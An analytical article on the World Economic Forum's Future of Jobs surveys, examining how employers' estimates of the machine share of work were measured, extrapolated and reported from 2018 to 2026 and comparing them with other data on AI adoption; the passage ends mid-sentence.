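# World Economic Forum forecasts of how work is divided between people and machines

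## How employers' answers became a percentage of work

The World Economic Forum, the international organisation best known for its yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, has published the Future of Jobs Reports since 2016. They cover how large employers expect technology and the economy to change their workforces. Each report draws on the Forum's Future of Jobs Survey of companies. Since the 2018 edition, the Forum has asked employers in the survey how work in their organisations is divided between people on one side and machines and algorithms on the other, and how they expect it to be divided some years ahead. It calls the dividing line the human–machine frontier. The percentage on the machine side is the machine share.

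The machine share made headlines in September 2018. The World Economic Forum put the forecast in the title of a press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), and the NZ Herald gave the figure as 52 percent of hours. The survey behind the forecast had 313 responses.

### Tasks, jobs and hours

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* defines tasks as the actions that turn inputs into valuable outputs. A job is made up of tasks. An accounts clerk, for instance, enters invoices, chases late payers and explains bills over the phone. If software takes over the invoices, the machine share of the clerk's work rises, but the job may well survive. The report supports this point with an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consultancy, that existing technology could automate at least 30 percent of the tasks in nearly two-thirds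 of job roles, but more than 70 percent in only about a quarter.

The 2018 figures are in task hours, the time spent on work tasks. In the Forum's example, a split of 75 to 25 means that people do 45 minutes of every hour spent on a task and machines do 15. The human share can fall without people working less. Suppose people spend 75 hours a week on a task and machines spend 25. If the firm triples the machine hours and keeps human hours the same, the machine share rises from 25 to 50 percent.

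A percentage of work could mean a share of time or a share of output, and the two can differ widely. A payroll program may finish in two minutes what used to take a clerk two days, so it accounts for almost none of the time but nearly all of the output. The 45-and-15 example suggests counting time, but it seems unlikely that many executives answered that way, and the Forum's guide to the figures has no rule for converting one measure into the other.

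### Who answered

Most respondents are senior people in human resources. In 2018 the World Economic Forum aimed the questionnaire mainly at heads of human resources. In *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020), 52 percent of respondents worked in human resources, and others worked in departments such as finance, operations and strategy. Chief executives made up 12 percent of respondents, other top executives 59 percent and middle managers 25 percent.

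The Forum recruits firms through its own networks. In 2018 it approached its member companies and asked regional partners to approach leading firms in each country, including some of the hundred largest employers by staff or revenue. In 2020 it added contacts from its skills programmes in countries such as South Africa and India. The sample isn't random, because it includes only firms that the Forum or a partner approached and where someone agreed to answer, so the usual margins of error don't apply.

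The survey's scope excludes small and medium-sized firms and informal work, the unregistered employment that is common in developing economies. In 2020 the Forum set a minimum company size of 100 employees. It was less strict in 2018, when 12 percent of the responding companies had 100 employees or fewer, though 47 percent had more than 10,000. The 2018 respondents employed 15 million people, about half a percent of a world workforce that the Forum put at more than three billion. The Forum argues that large employers affect more than their own workers, because local firms depend on them and because they lead in adopting new technology. That is plausible for a car maker and its suppliers, but less obviously true for informal work such as street trading.

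The sample has also changed. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) drew on nearly three times as many companies as the 2020 edition, and the 2025 edition drew on even more. The last column below shows the average number of employees per firm.

| Edition | Firms | Employees | Economies | Employees per firm (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 313 | over 15 million | 20 | 48,000 |
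| 2020 | 291 | over 7.7 million | 26 | 26,000 |
| 2023 | 803 | over 11.3 million | 45 | 14,000 |
| 2025 | over 1,000 | over 14 million | 55 | 14,000 |

The average firm surveyed in 2023 was less than a third the size of the average firm surveyed in 2018. At least 512 of the 803 firms in the 2023 sample were not in the 2020 sample, which had only 291. Part of any change in the machine share between editions may therefore come from surveying different firms, rather than from changes in how firms work.

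The Forum collected the 2020 answers between January and September. Only 24 percent had come in by 23 March, when the pandemic was already affecting most economies, so most respondents were describing the future of their firms during a lockdown or its aftermath. The Forum advised caution because companies might not yet have understood how the health crisis would affect them.

### Nine kinds of task

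The Forum gave its results for nine broad task categories, and employers did not assess their operations task by task. The categories come from Generalized Work Activities, a section of the US Department of Labor's O*NET database that describes work in terms that fit any occupation. Such broad categories are useful for comparing a bank with a mine, but they require a retailer to give one number for "communicating and interacting" that covers the shop floor, the call centre and the legal department.

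These are the machine shares that the Forum published in 2018, with employers' forecasts for 2022:

| Task category | 2018 (%) | 2022 forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Information and data processing | 47 | 62 |
| Looking for and receiving job-related information | 36 | 55 |
| Performing complex and technical activities | 34 | 46 |
| Performing physical and manual work activities | 31 | 44 |
| Identifying and evaluating job-relevant information | 29 | 46 |
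| Administering | 28 | 44 |
| Communicating and interacting | 23 | 31 |
| Coordinating, developing, managing and advising | 19 | 29 |
| Reasoning and decision-making | 19 | 28 |

In 2018 employers attributed less than half of the work in every category to machines. By 2022 they expected machines to do at least half of the work in the table's top two categories, both of which involve handling information. They expected the smallest rise, eight percentage points, in communicating. The figures are not reliable to the last digit, because the Forum gives 46 percent for data processing and 18 percent for reasoning in its summary of the survey, but 47 and 19 in its chart.

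### From nine numbers to one

The Forum put machines' share of task hours at 29 percent in 2018 and forecast 42 percent for 2022. The simple averages of its figures for the nine categories are 29.6 percent (266 ÷ 9) for 2018 and 42.8 percent (385 ÷ 9) for 2022. Both are within a point of the published totals, which suggests that the Forum weighted each category equally, regardless of how many hours firms spend on it.

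The published figures don't show how the Forum weighted the nine categories to get 29 percent. More than one set of weights comes close. For example, counting data processing and communicating twice each gives 30.5. The Forum also describes its 29 percent as an average "across the 12 industries", so it may have averaged the results again by industry. If every industry counted equally, aviation and travel, with about 430,000 employees in the sample, had the same weight as the consumer industry, with 4.3 million. The Forum also reports that employers expected machines to increase their contribution to specific tasks by 57 percent on average, but the growth rates for the nine categories in the table average about 46 percent. The methodology appendix has no formula that shows how the Forum calculated these averages.

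Why care about the weights? Take a firm that spends 10 percent of its hours on data processing and 90 percent on communicating, and suppose its machine shares match the 2018 figures of 47 and 23 percent. Its true machine share is

0.10 × 47 + 0.90 × 23 = 25.4 percent.

The simple average of 47 and 23 is 35, which is nearly ten points too high even though everyone at the firm has answered honestly. Depending on how hours are divided among all nine categories, the 2018 total could in principle be anywhere between 19 and 47 percent. Real economies won't be at either end, but the range shows how much the total can depend on the weights.

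The Forum seems to have had some of the information it needed. Its 2018 industry profiles list the three tasks that took the most hours in each industry. In financial services, these were administering, communicating, and information and data processing. By 2020 the Forum may have been using such information. That year's sample profile, for advanced manufacturing, has a separate bar for all tasks, which puts people's share of the work at 48.5 percent by 2024. The nine categories in the same chart average 52.4 percent. A simple average would not give the lower figure, but giving physical work extra weight could, since people's share of that work was only 44.1 percent. If so, the overall figures for 2018 and 2020 may be different kinds of average, and a small difference between them would mean very little.

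### What the Forum asked

For 2018, neither the methodology appendix nor the guide to the profiles gives the exact question employers answered. The Forum writes only that they estimated the current and future "division of labour between humans, machines and algorithms".

In the question printed in the 2020 guide, the World Economic Forum asked employers "what proportion of time spent doing tasks in your organization" was currently "spent by your employees performing the work". Employers gave the human share, and the rest was attributed to machines. An analyst's afternoon in a spreadsheet presumably counted as human time, no matter how much of the calculation the software did. Employers had no separate answer for work that people and machines do together until the Forum changed the question in 2025.

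The 2020 edition is also inconsistent about dates and units. The guide gives the forecast year as 2024, which fits the four-year outlook described in the methodology appendix, but the main text gives it as 2025. This one-year discrepancy makes it harder to check the forecast against what happened. The main chart has "share of tasks" in its title but "share of task hours" on its axis. Hours is the better reading, since the question was about time.

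The 2023 wording is odder because it describes the time being estimated in two ways. In a copy of the World Economic Forum's guide on the document-hosting site RELAYTO, employers estimate, for the present and for five years ahead, how much of their organisation's time on each kind of task "cannot be automated" and "is thus spent by your human workforce". The guide defines automated as "performed by machines and algorithms".

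The share of time that cannot be automated is different from the share of work that people do. A firm's clerks might still match invoices to orders by hand, although it could buy software to do it. All of that time could be automated, so the human share is zero by the first measure. But people do all of the matching, so it is 100 percent by the second. The question connects the two measures with the word "thus", which is correct only for a firm that has already automated everything it could. A respondent who took "cannot" literally would have reported too little human work and so too large a machine share. It is not known how many did. The World Economic Forum treats the answers as a description of work that machines already do, including in its overall estimate of 34 percent. If the copy of the question is accurate, its wording does not fully support that interpretation.

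### Guesses and plans

A head of human resources has headcounts, job descriptions and perhaps timesheets. Few firms can have a record of how many hours they used algorithms for "reasoning and decision-making", and it isn't clear what such a record would contain. The obvious objection to the survey is that executives are guessing, and that averaging 300 guesses gives a number that looks more reliable than it is.

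*Preparing the Future Workforce*, the web version of the first part of the World Economic Forum's 2018 report, describes its findings as "not foregone conclusions" but trends that emerge from decisions companies have taken or are considering. On this view, employers' answers are valuable because the people giving them help to decide what happens next. The argument has some merit, since a company that has budgeted for warehouse robots knows something about its next four years that no outside economist does.

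But the reply supports only the employers' answers about 2022. Their plans are not evidence of how much work machines were doing in 2018, which somebody would have to measure, and every forecast in the table starts from an estimate of that kind. An employer can describe its plans perfectly and still be wrong by ten percentage points about how much of its work machines do today. One company's intentions are also weak evidence of what its competitors will do, and weaker still for small firms that never saw the questionnaire. In 2020 the Forum itself warned against treating its results as representative of all trends across an industry or country.

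## The 2018 and 2020 forecasts and what employers reported in 2023

In the 2018 survey, employers expected the machine share of work to rise from 29 to 42 percent by 2022, the latest year the survey covered. Some industries expected larger increases. According to the World Economic Forum, financial firms expected the machine share of their administrative work to rise from 36 to 61 percent, and energy companies expected a rise from 38 to 56 percent in physical and manual work. But the forecast that made the news was for 2025, three years beyond the period the survey covered.

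### Where the 52 percent came from

The World Economic Forum opened its press release with the 2025 forecast and put employers' own forecast for 2022 much further down. It gave the 2025 figure only as "more than half".

Agence France-Presse reported the day the World Economic Forum study was published that robots would handle 52 percent of current tasks. Keaten's Associated Press article, *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025* (2018), gave the figure as a share of hours. Axios' *Machines will do half our labor in less than 8 years* (2018) reported 42 percent by 2022 and "an accelerated 52%" by 2025.

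The findings, methodology appendix and profile guide in the Forum's 2018 report contain no machine share for 2025 and no method for calculating one. *5 things to know about the future of jobs*, a summary by two of the Forum's project leads, Till Leopold and Vesselina Ratcheva, gives figures only up to 2022. Saadia Zahidi, who headed the centre that produced the report, credited it with the 2025 claim, but also recommended it in *5 ways for workers to win in the robot age* (Zahidi, 2018) for its focus on the near term, "unlike long-term predictions and scenarios". Several newsrooms had the same 2025 figure within days, so it probably came from the Forum, perhaps from the infographics that accompanied the press release.

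A straight line through the employers' two figures leads to it:

(42 − 29) ÷ 4 = 3.25 points a year

42 + (3 × 3.25) = 51.75 percent

That rounds to 52. Growth at a constant percentage rate would have given 55. This is only an inference about what the Forum did, and other methods come close. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, for example, gives just under 53. But the Forum said it had asked employers about the period up to 2022, so any figure for 2025 was presumably an extrapolation.

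If the 52 percent for 2025 comes from extending a straight line through the 42 percent forecast for 2022, employers didn't forecast it themselves. Extending the line also magnifies any error in their 2022 forecast. For every point by which 42 percent was too high, the line is 1.75 points too high by 2025.

Some of the coverage made the forecast sound more dramatic than it was. The machine share was forecast to rise at a nearly steady pace, by 13 points in four years and then ten in three, rather than to accelerate. With a rise from 29 to 52 percent, machines would take over about a third of the work people were doing (23 of 71 percentage points), but Axios wrote that more than half of the tasks done by human workers were on course to switch to machines. The machine category includes all software, so "robots" is a misleading word for it. Depending on the industry, only 23 to 37 percent of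 the companies surveyed planned to invest in robots by 2022.

### Equal time by 2025

In October 2020 the World Economic Forum forecast that by 2025 people and machines would spend equal amounts of time on current tasks. Machines handled around a third at the time, according to The Star's *Machines to 'do half of all work tasks by 2025'* (2020). Zahidi repeated the forecast in an Associated Press interview, saying that the tasks of today would be "equally done by machines" within five years (Keaten, 2020, *Study: COVID speeds up human vs machine standoff over work*).

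In the web version of the 2020 report, the World Economic Forum describes parity between people and machines by 2025 as a central finding of the 2018 edition that "continues to hold". In 2018, though, it had told the press that machines would do more of the work than people.

Three years later, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) gave the 2020 forecast of "parity" as 47 percent of work done by machines. The word was imprecise, since people would still do 53 percent. The forecast for 2025 had also dropped from 52 percent in 2018 to 47 percent in 2020, while the Forum was describing it as unchanged.

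Whether employers in 2020 expected faster change than those in 2018 depends on the end date of the 2020 forecast. A rise from 33 to 47 percent over five years is 2.8 points a year, slightly slower than the 3.25 points a year in the 2018 forecast. If the 2020 forecast was for 2024, the year given in the Forum's guide, the rise would be 3.5 points a year, slightly faster than in the 2018 forecast.

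The Forum's 2020 chart ranks the task categories, apparently by machine share, in much the same order as in 2018, with data processing at the top and coordinating and managing at the bottom. The main difference is that administering has moved above the bar for all tasks combined, and physical work has moved just below it. The low position of physical work is hard to reconcile with the Forum's text, which lists some traditional manual labour among the work that machines would mainly do.

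The pandemic influenced these answers, though perhaps less than the Forum suggested. When asked how they were responding to COVID-19, 84 percent of employers said they would speed up the digitalisation of work processes, and 50 percent said they would speed up the automation of tasks. The World Economic Forum blurs the two in its text, writing that just over 80 percent were accelerating the "automation of their work processes". The 50 percent figure is more relevant because digitalisation includes video conferencing, the example given in the Forum's chart, which doesn't transfer a manager's part in a meeting to a machine.

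In both 2018 and 2020, employers expected the machine share to rise by around three points a year. The World Economic Forum noted in 2023 that the 2020 edition had come out during lockdowns, "when expectations for increasing automation were high". But lockdowns can't be the main reason for those expectations, because employers had expected about the same rise before the pandemic.

### What employers said in 2023

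In the 2023 edition, employers estimated that machines did 34 percent of tasks, one percentage point above the 2020 figure. The World Economic Forum called the increase negligible and acknowledged that it contradicted the 2020 forecast. Employers now expected machines to do 42 percent of tasks by 2027, ranging from 35 percent of reasoning and decision-making to 65 percent of information and data processing. The Forum left open how generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, would change the division of work.

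The Forum's description of the new forecast as a five-point cut, from 47 to 42 percent, understates the change, because the 47 percent was for 2025 and the 42 percent is for 2027. If machines' share of work rose steadily from 34 percent in 2023 to 42 percent in 2027, it would be 38 percent in 2025, nine points below what employers had forecast for that year.

Employers in 2018 had also forecast that machines would reach 42 percent, but by 2022. In 2023, employers expected machines to reach that level by 2027. The forecast for reasoning and decision-making, however, rose from 28 percent by 2022 to 35 percent by 2027.

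### Scoring the forecasts

The World Economic Forum dates the 2023 answers to 2022 and 2023, which is close enough to check the 2018 forecast for 2022. It is useful to compare that forecast with a forecast of no change. Anyone could have predicted no change without a survey, so employers who knew their own companies' plans should have forecast more accurately.

The second row below shows the same test for the 2020 forecast. That forecast gave no figure for 2023, so the 41 percent is read off a straight line between 33 percent in 2020 and 47 percent in 2025.

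| Forecast | Expected (%) | Reported in 2023 (%) | Miss (points) | Miss if no change assumed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2018, for 2022 | 42 | 34 | 8 | 5 |
| Made in 2020, for 2023 (interpolated) | 41 | 34 | 7 | 1 |

Employers correctly predicted in 2018 that machines would do a larger share of work, but they expected an increase of 13 percentage points by 2022 and in 2023 reported an increase of five. Assuming no change would have been more accurate than either the 2018 or the 2020 forecast.

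The finding that employers' 2018 forecast was less accurate than a no-change forecast is fragile. The two would have tied if employers in 2023 had answered 35.5 percent, halfway between 29 and 42. That is only 1.5 points above their actual answer, and surveying different firms could easily make that much difference. The finding that employers' forecast was too high is much more secure, since the 2023 figure would have to be eight points too low for the forecast to have been right.

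The 2023 figure may be somewhat too low for a fair comparison. The firms in the 2023 sample were smaller on average, and smaller firms may automate less. The tasks may differ too. In 2018 the World Economic Forum described a shift within existing work tasks, whereas employers in 2023 described whatever work their firms did by then. If a firm had 100 hours of work in 2018 and machines came to do 42 of them, the forecast would be exactly right for those tasks. But if the firm also added 20 hours of new work, all done by people, the machine share would be 42 out of 120, or 35 percent. Twenty hours of entirely new kinds of work is a lot to add in four years, but even ten would bring the share down to 38 percent.

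By contrast, if the ambiguous wording of the 2023 question inflated the machine share, the forecast missed by more than eight points. Both figures are employers' estimates, so comparing them shows that employers in 2023 did not report what employers in 2018 had expected, but does not show how much work machines did.

### Why the reported share rose so little

The World Economic Forum explained the one-point rise by suggesting that "augmentation rather than automation" had taken place since 2020, meaning that companies had used technology to help people with their tasks instead of handing the tasks over to machines.

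This may well have happened, but the survey can't show it, because employers could attribute work only to people or to machines. For example, an insurance clerk who used to spend an hour on each claim might now spend 40 minutes because software drafts the letter, which is augmentation. An employer who counts the clerk's time will report that people do all of the work, as would an employer whose clerks had no new software. Another employer might count the 20 minutes saved as the software's work, which would make augmentation look like automation. A flat machine share could therefore mean a lot of augmentation or none.

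The Forum had drawn the same conclusion from the opposite result in 2018. Its industry profiles that year put charts showing a steep rise in the machine share under the heading "Augmentation of key job tasks". If a steep rise and a flat line both count as signs of augmentation, neither is much evidence for it. Zahidi saw the risk at the time, writing that the concept had to be more than "a euphemism for simple automation".

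A simpler explanation is that companies didn't carry out their plans, or carried them out late. When the World Economic Forum asked employers in 2020 what stood in the way of new technology, 55 percent named skills gaps in the local labour market, 47 percent an inability to attract specialists, 39 percent a poor understanding of the opportunities, and 32 percent a shortage of capital. The pandemic probably made the shortage of capital worse. It gave firms a reason to automate, but it also cut their revenue, and the Forum noted a marked fall in capital spending in several industries.

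Companies may also have adopted AI later than they expected. In 2018, 73 percent said they were likely to adopt machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, by 2022. In 2023, about three-quarters were looking to adopt AI by 2027. The two questions differed, and a firm that already used some AI might have said yes to both. Still, if most companies had adopted machine learning by 2022, one might expect the machine share to have risen by more than one point between 2020 and 2023.

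Changes in the sample could also have hidden a real increase. Suppose all 291 firms from the 2020 survey answered again in 2023, and their average machine share had risen from 33 to 40 percent. If the 512 new firms averaged 31 percent, the overall figure would still be 34 percent. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it would be consistent with the published totals. The Forum could show whether it did by publishing separate results for firms that took part in both surveys.

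Finally, a one-point change may not mean anything. Both figures are rounded, so even without other errors the rise could have been anything from almost nothing to almost two points. Errors of this size can't explain why employers had expected a rise of 14 points in five years, but they do matter when the Forum asks why automation stalled after 2020. The reported share rose by four points between 2018 and 2020 and by one point between 2020 and 2023. If the 2020 figure was two points too high, because of who answered that year or how the Forum averaged the answers, the true shares were 29, 31 and 34 percent, a steady rise of one point a year with no stall. It would then be unclear why employers, in three surveys in a row, expected the machine share to rise two or three times as fast.

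## The three-way split of 2025 and how it compares with earlier figures

The World Economic Forum changed its question for *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), although repeating the earlier one might have shown whether automation had really stalled after 2020. Employers estimated that people did 47 percent of work tasks mainly on their own, technology did 22 percent, and the two did 30 percent together. By 2030, employers expected a nearly even split among the three.

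| Who does the task | Now (%) | 2030 forecast (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly people | 47 | 33 | −14 |
| People and technology together | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Mainly technology | 22 | 34 | +12 |

The first column adds up to 99 because of rounding. "Now" means mid-2024, because the Forum collected its 1,043 responses between May and September of that year.

### What changed in the question

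The World Economic Forum does not give the wording of the survey question in its methodology appendix. It mentions only that one part of the survey, "People and Technology", covered automation and augmentation in jobs and tasks, and that it had refined several questions and added others. The closest wording is in a chart label in the country profiles, which in Romania's profile describes the percentage of tasks completed by "predominantly people, predominantly technology, or a combination of both".

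That label points to two changes. Employers could now choose a third answer, for tasks that people and machines do together. They also seem to have sorted tasks by who or what mainly does them, whereas in 2020 and 2023 the Forum had asked them to divide time between people and machines.

The second change matters as much as the first. A firm might have ten tasks of equal length, with machines accounting for 30 percent of the time in each. Its machine share would be 30 percent under the 2020 question. Under the new one, the firm could reasonably report that people mainly do all ten tasks, making its technology share zero. So the drop from 34 percent in the 2023 edition to 22 percent in the 2025 edition doesn't show that automation receded, since employers who used to credit machines with part of a shared task could now put the whole task in the combined class.

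The boundary between the human and combined classes is unclear. The World Economic Forum describes the human class both as tasks that people perform "mainly" alone and as tasks they perform "solely or predominantly", without giving a threshold. Nearly all office work involves a computer, so an accountant's work preparing annual accounts in a spreadsheet could belong in either class. Two firms that work in exactly the same way could therefore give very different answers.

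The unit is no clearer, since one chart gives shares of tasks while the title of the next refers to "total firm output". The Forum also raised the minimum company size it aimed for from 100 employees in 2020 to 500, so the sample changed as well as the question.

### Turning three shares back into one

To compare the 2025 answers with the earlier forecasts, one has to decide how much of the combined work to credit to machines. Call that fraction *m*. If machines also do all of the technology tasks and none of the human ones, then

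machine share = 22 + 30*m* percent.

| Machines' part of combined tasks (*m*) | Machine share (%) | Earlier figure that it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | none |
| 0.4 | 34 | employers' estimate in 2023 |
| 0.5 | 37 | none |
| 0.83 | 47 | 2020 forecast for 2025 |
| 1 | 52 | 2018 forecast for 2025 |

The last row is easy to misread. People do part of every combined task, or employers would have put it in the technology class, so the combined work should not all be counted as machine work. Counting it that way would make the 2018 forecast exactly right, since 22 and 30 add up to 52. Crediting it all to people would be just as justified, and would make the forecast 30 points too high. Counting it all as machine work would also mean that the machine share had jumped from 34 to 52 percent between two editions, after rising by only five points in the previous five years.

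If anything, a strict reading of the 2020 question would instead put much of the combined work on the human side, because the question counted employees' time.

If "mainly" means at least two-thirds, machines do between one-third and two-thirds of a combined task. With *m* in that range, the machine share is between 32 and 42 percent. Both forecasts for 2025 are higher.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that people do all of the mainly human tasks and machines do all of the mainly technological ones. If each does 10 percent of the other's tasks, the formula becomes 24.5 + 30*m*, and an even split of the combined work gives 39.5 percent. Machines would have to do three-quarters of the combined work to reach 47 percent, and more than nine-tenths to reach 52 percent.

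The 2018 forecast was therefore very probably too high, even by employers' own account. The 2020 forecast was probably too high as well, though the assumptions that would make it correct are less strained. Employers answered in 2024 and the forecasts were for 2025, but another year at the pace they expected would add only two or three points. It is much harder to say how far off the forecasts were, because nobody asked employers about *m*. Records of how people use AI help somewhat, but they cover only one kind of technology.

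The 2023 forecast does better. A straight line from 34 percent in 2023 to 42 percent in 2027 passes through 36 percent in 2024, and splitting the combined work evenly gives 37 percent. It would be the first of the Forum's forecasts to look on track, but that depends on the value chosen for *m*.

For 2030, the formula is 34 + 33*m*, so an even split would give a machine share of 50.5 percent. On that reading, employers now expect machines to do half the work in 2030, five years later than the 2018 and 2020 editions forecast. They expect a rise of 13.5 points in five or six years, more than twice the pace they reported between 2018 and 2023.

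### Automation or augmentation

The third answer should have allowed the Forum to test its claim that companies were using technology to help people rather than replace them. Employers' expectations for 2030 point towards replacement. The World Economic Forum attributes nearly 82 percent of the expected fall in human-only work to automation and 19 percent to augmentation. (The chart has 81.5 percent, and both halves round up.)

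The Forum appears to divide the rise in technology's share by the fall in people's share. The rounded figures give 12 ÷ 14, or 86 percent. Rounding explains the difference, since the Forum puts the fall at "nearly 15" points, and 12 ÷ 14.7 gives just under 82 percent.

Because the three shares must add up to 100, any fall in the people-only share must raise at least one of the other two. The calculation uses only the totals, so it can't show which tasks moved. Suppose that out of every hundred tasks, 15 that people did alone become combined tasks, and 12 that were already combined pass to technology. For instance, a clerk who wrote letters alone now uses software to draft them, while the software alone now checks claims that the two used to check together. No task has gone directly from people to technology. Yet technology's share has risen by 12 points and the people-only share has fallen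 by 15, so under the formula, automation accounts for 80 percent of the change.

In this example, augmentation accounts for every task that left the human class. The 82 percent fairly describes which class is expected to grow, but it isn't evidence that employers plan to replace people in four out of five of the tasks concerned.

### Oil, insurance and hospitals

In some industries the automation figure is above 100 percent because technology's share of tasks is expected to grow by more than the human share falls. Oil and gas companies expected the human share to fall by ten points by 2030, and the World Economic Forum attributed 146 percent of that fall to automation. Technology's share must therefore rise by 14.6 points, with ten coming from the human share and the other 4.6 from combined work.

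The same pattern is milder in chemicals and advanced materials, where a ten-point fall and a figure of 113 percent mean that combined work shrinks by 1.3 points. The Forum also lists financial services and electronics as above 100 percent, but both round to 100 in its chart, so combined work hardly changes in either.

In insurance and pensions, technology takes over 97 percent of the share of work that people lose, and combined work takes the other 3 percent. In medical and healthcare services, technology takes 54 percent and combined work 46 percent. The insurance figure doesn't necessarily mean that insurers have little interest in having people and software work together.

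But insurers expected people and technology to do 41 percent of their tasks together by 2030, well above the average of 33, and the Forum describes the industry as having higher-than-average augmentation. The two figures are consistent because the 97 percent measures change from 2024 to 2030. Even if the human share in insurance fell by 20 points, combined work would grow by only 0.6 points. Insurers must therefore have put about 40 percent of their tasks in the combined class in 2024, so an industry can have a high automation figure because much of its work was already augmented.

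The industry figures also rest on small groups of firms. The 1,043 respondents were spread over 22 industries, and each firm could choose up to three, so the average industry had between 47 and 142 responses. The percentages come from dividing one small change by another, which magnifies any error. If oil and gas companies' answers about technology were off by two points, the 146 percent could have been 126 or 166. The gap between insurance and healthcare is wide enough to take seriously, but rankings of industries a few points apart are unreliable.

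### Shares and the amount of work

The World Economic Forum cautions that the comparison covers only proportions, not changes in the total amount of work. People and machines might both get more done in 2030 than in 2025. It concludes that any worry about people "running out of things to do" would be misplaced.

The shares don't measure the total amount of work, so they can neither predict nor rule out a fall in the amount people do. That depends on how much the total grows. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks of equal size, and people do 47 of them alone. If that share falls to 33 percent by 2030, the firm would need about 142 tasks for people to still do 47 alone. Few large companies could count on that much growth, which is 42 percent in five years, or about 7 percent a year.

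The total number of tasks needs to grow much less if combined tasks also count as work for people. People take part in 77 of every 100 tasks now and 66 in 2030, so growth of 17 percent, or about 3 percent a year, would keep the number of tasks involving people constant. That is a more ordinary rate of growth, although people's part in each combined task might shrink.

Another part of the survey gives better support for the Forum's optimism. The Forum combined employers' expectations for individual occupations with international employment data and forecast that 170 million jobs would appear and 92 million would disappear by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. This forecast also relies on employers' expectations, but it does concern the number of jobs.

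The Forum also worries that if machines and proprietary algorithms produce a growing share of a firm's earnings, workers may get a smaller share, even when they have plenty to do. It sees combined work as one way for people to keep a stake in those earnings, and in its conclusions it leaves open the right balance between automation and augmentation. That balance can't be determined from the task shares, which don't measure pay or the value of each task.

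### The edition of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the World Economic Forum published a new edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), which covers more than 1,500 employers and looks ahead to 2032. It is uncertain whether this edition updates the three-way split. The Forum's summaries of the jobs and skills findings give no new figures for the split, and neither does Tilo's *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain* (2026), which concentrates on jobs and training.

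*One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) reports that employers anticipate using AI in 79 percent of roles and expect productivity gains from it in more than half. Readers could mistake this new 79 percent figure for a machine share, but a role may count towards it even if AI helps with only one of its twenty tasks. If AI did a twentieth of the work in each of those roles, its share of all work would be about 4 percent. The figure also leaves out software and machinery that don't use AI, which the Forum's earlier machine shares included. Tilo reports that 59 percent of employers plan to redesign jobs, so many evidently expect the division of work within those roles to change, but that percentage counts employers and doesn't show how many tasks will move.

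## What other measurements show about automation at work

No statistical agency measures the machine share, so nobody can check employers' answers directly. Several other kinds of data provide indirect evidence. Statistical offices count the firms that use AI, economists ask workers how much they use it, and one AI company publishes analyses of what people do with its models. Robot counts cover part of physical work, and any large shift of work to machines should show up in productivity statistics. The AI data mostly start well after 2018, and they leave out the older software and machinery that the Forum's question covered.

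### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau publishes nationally representative figures every two weeks from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. The level is similar in the European Union, where the share of firms using AI rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu.

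Almost all of the European growth came after 2023, when the share was still 8.1 percent, according to figures from the EU's statistics agency that The Sofia Globe reported. The figures cover firms with ten or more employees, most of them far smaller than the companies the Forum surveyed. Still, the figures support the idea that the machine share rose so little between 2020 and 2023 partly because companies adopted AI later than planned.

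US figures on AI adoption from before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable, because the Census Bureau changed its survey question that month. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to write job adverts could have answered no before the change and yes after it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption had already grown 68 percent under the old wording in the year to September 2025.

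These surveys count a firm as a user whether AI does half of its work or drafts one newsletter a month. Firms that use AI are also larger on average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that those firms had 32 percent of employees. If AI did 5 percent of the work at each of them, it would do 1.6 percent of the work overall.

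The Census figures are more useful as a test of how well businesses forecast their own use of technology. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares what firms expected with what they reported six months later. American firms also expected too much in the third quarter of 2023, when they forecast that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter and it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025 their forecasts were much more accurate. Just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. The later result is encouraging, but six months is much shorter than the four or five years that the Forum asks about.

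### Hours with AI and hours saved

Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers instead of firms. They use a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives these results:

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 (%) | Second quarter of 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2 | 39.2 |
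| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Work hours saved | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The last row depends on a hypothetical question. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, explains that people who had used generative AI at work in the past week estimated how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They chose from brackets running from less than one hour to more than four. Non-users count as zero, so the figure ignores any time they lose correcting a colleague's AI-written report. The hours of use are also uncertain. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* gives a range of 1.3 to 5.4 percent for the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in late 2024.

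Workers report much more AI use than firms do. Around the end of 2025, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, while about 18 percent of firms used AI, according to Allen. Firm size explains part of the gap, but only 32 percent of employees worked at firms that reported using AI. The remaining AI users must work for firms that reported no AI use or for employers outside the Census survey, such as government bodies. Some managers evidently don't know how their staff use AI, and the same may be true of the Forum's respondents, most of whom work in human resources.

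Time with a tool is not time that the tool replaces, and the two lower rows of the table show how far apart they are. They also give a rough value for *m*, the machines' part of combined tasks, which the Forum never asked about. In the third quarter of 2024, around the time of the Forum's three-way survey, AI assisted 4.1 of every 100 work hours and saved 1.6. Without AI, the same work would have taken 5.7 hours, so AI's part of it was

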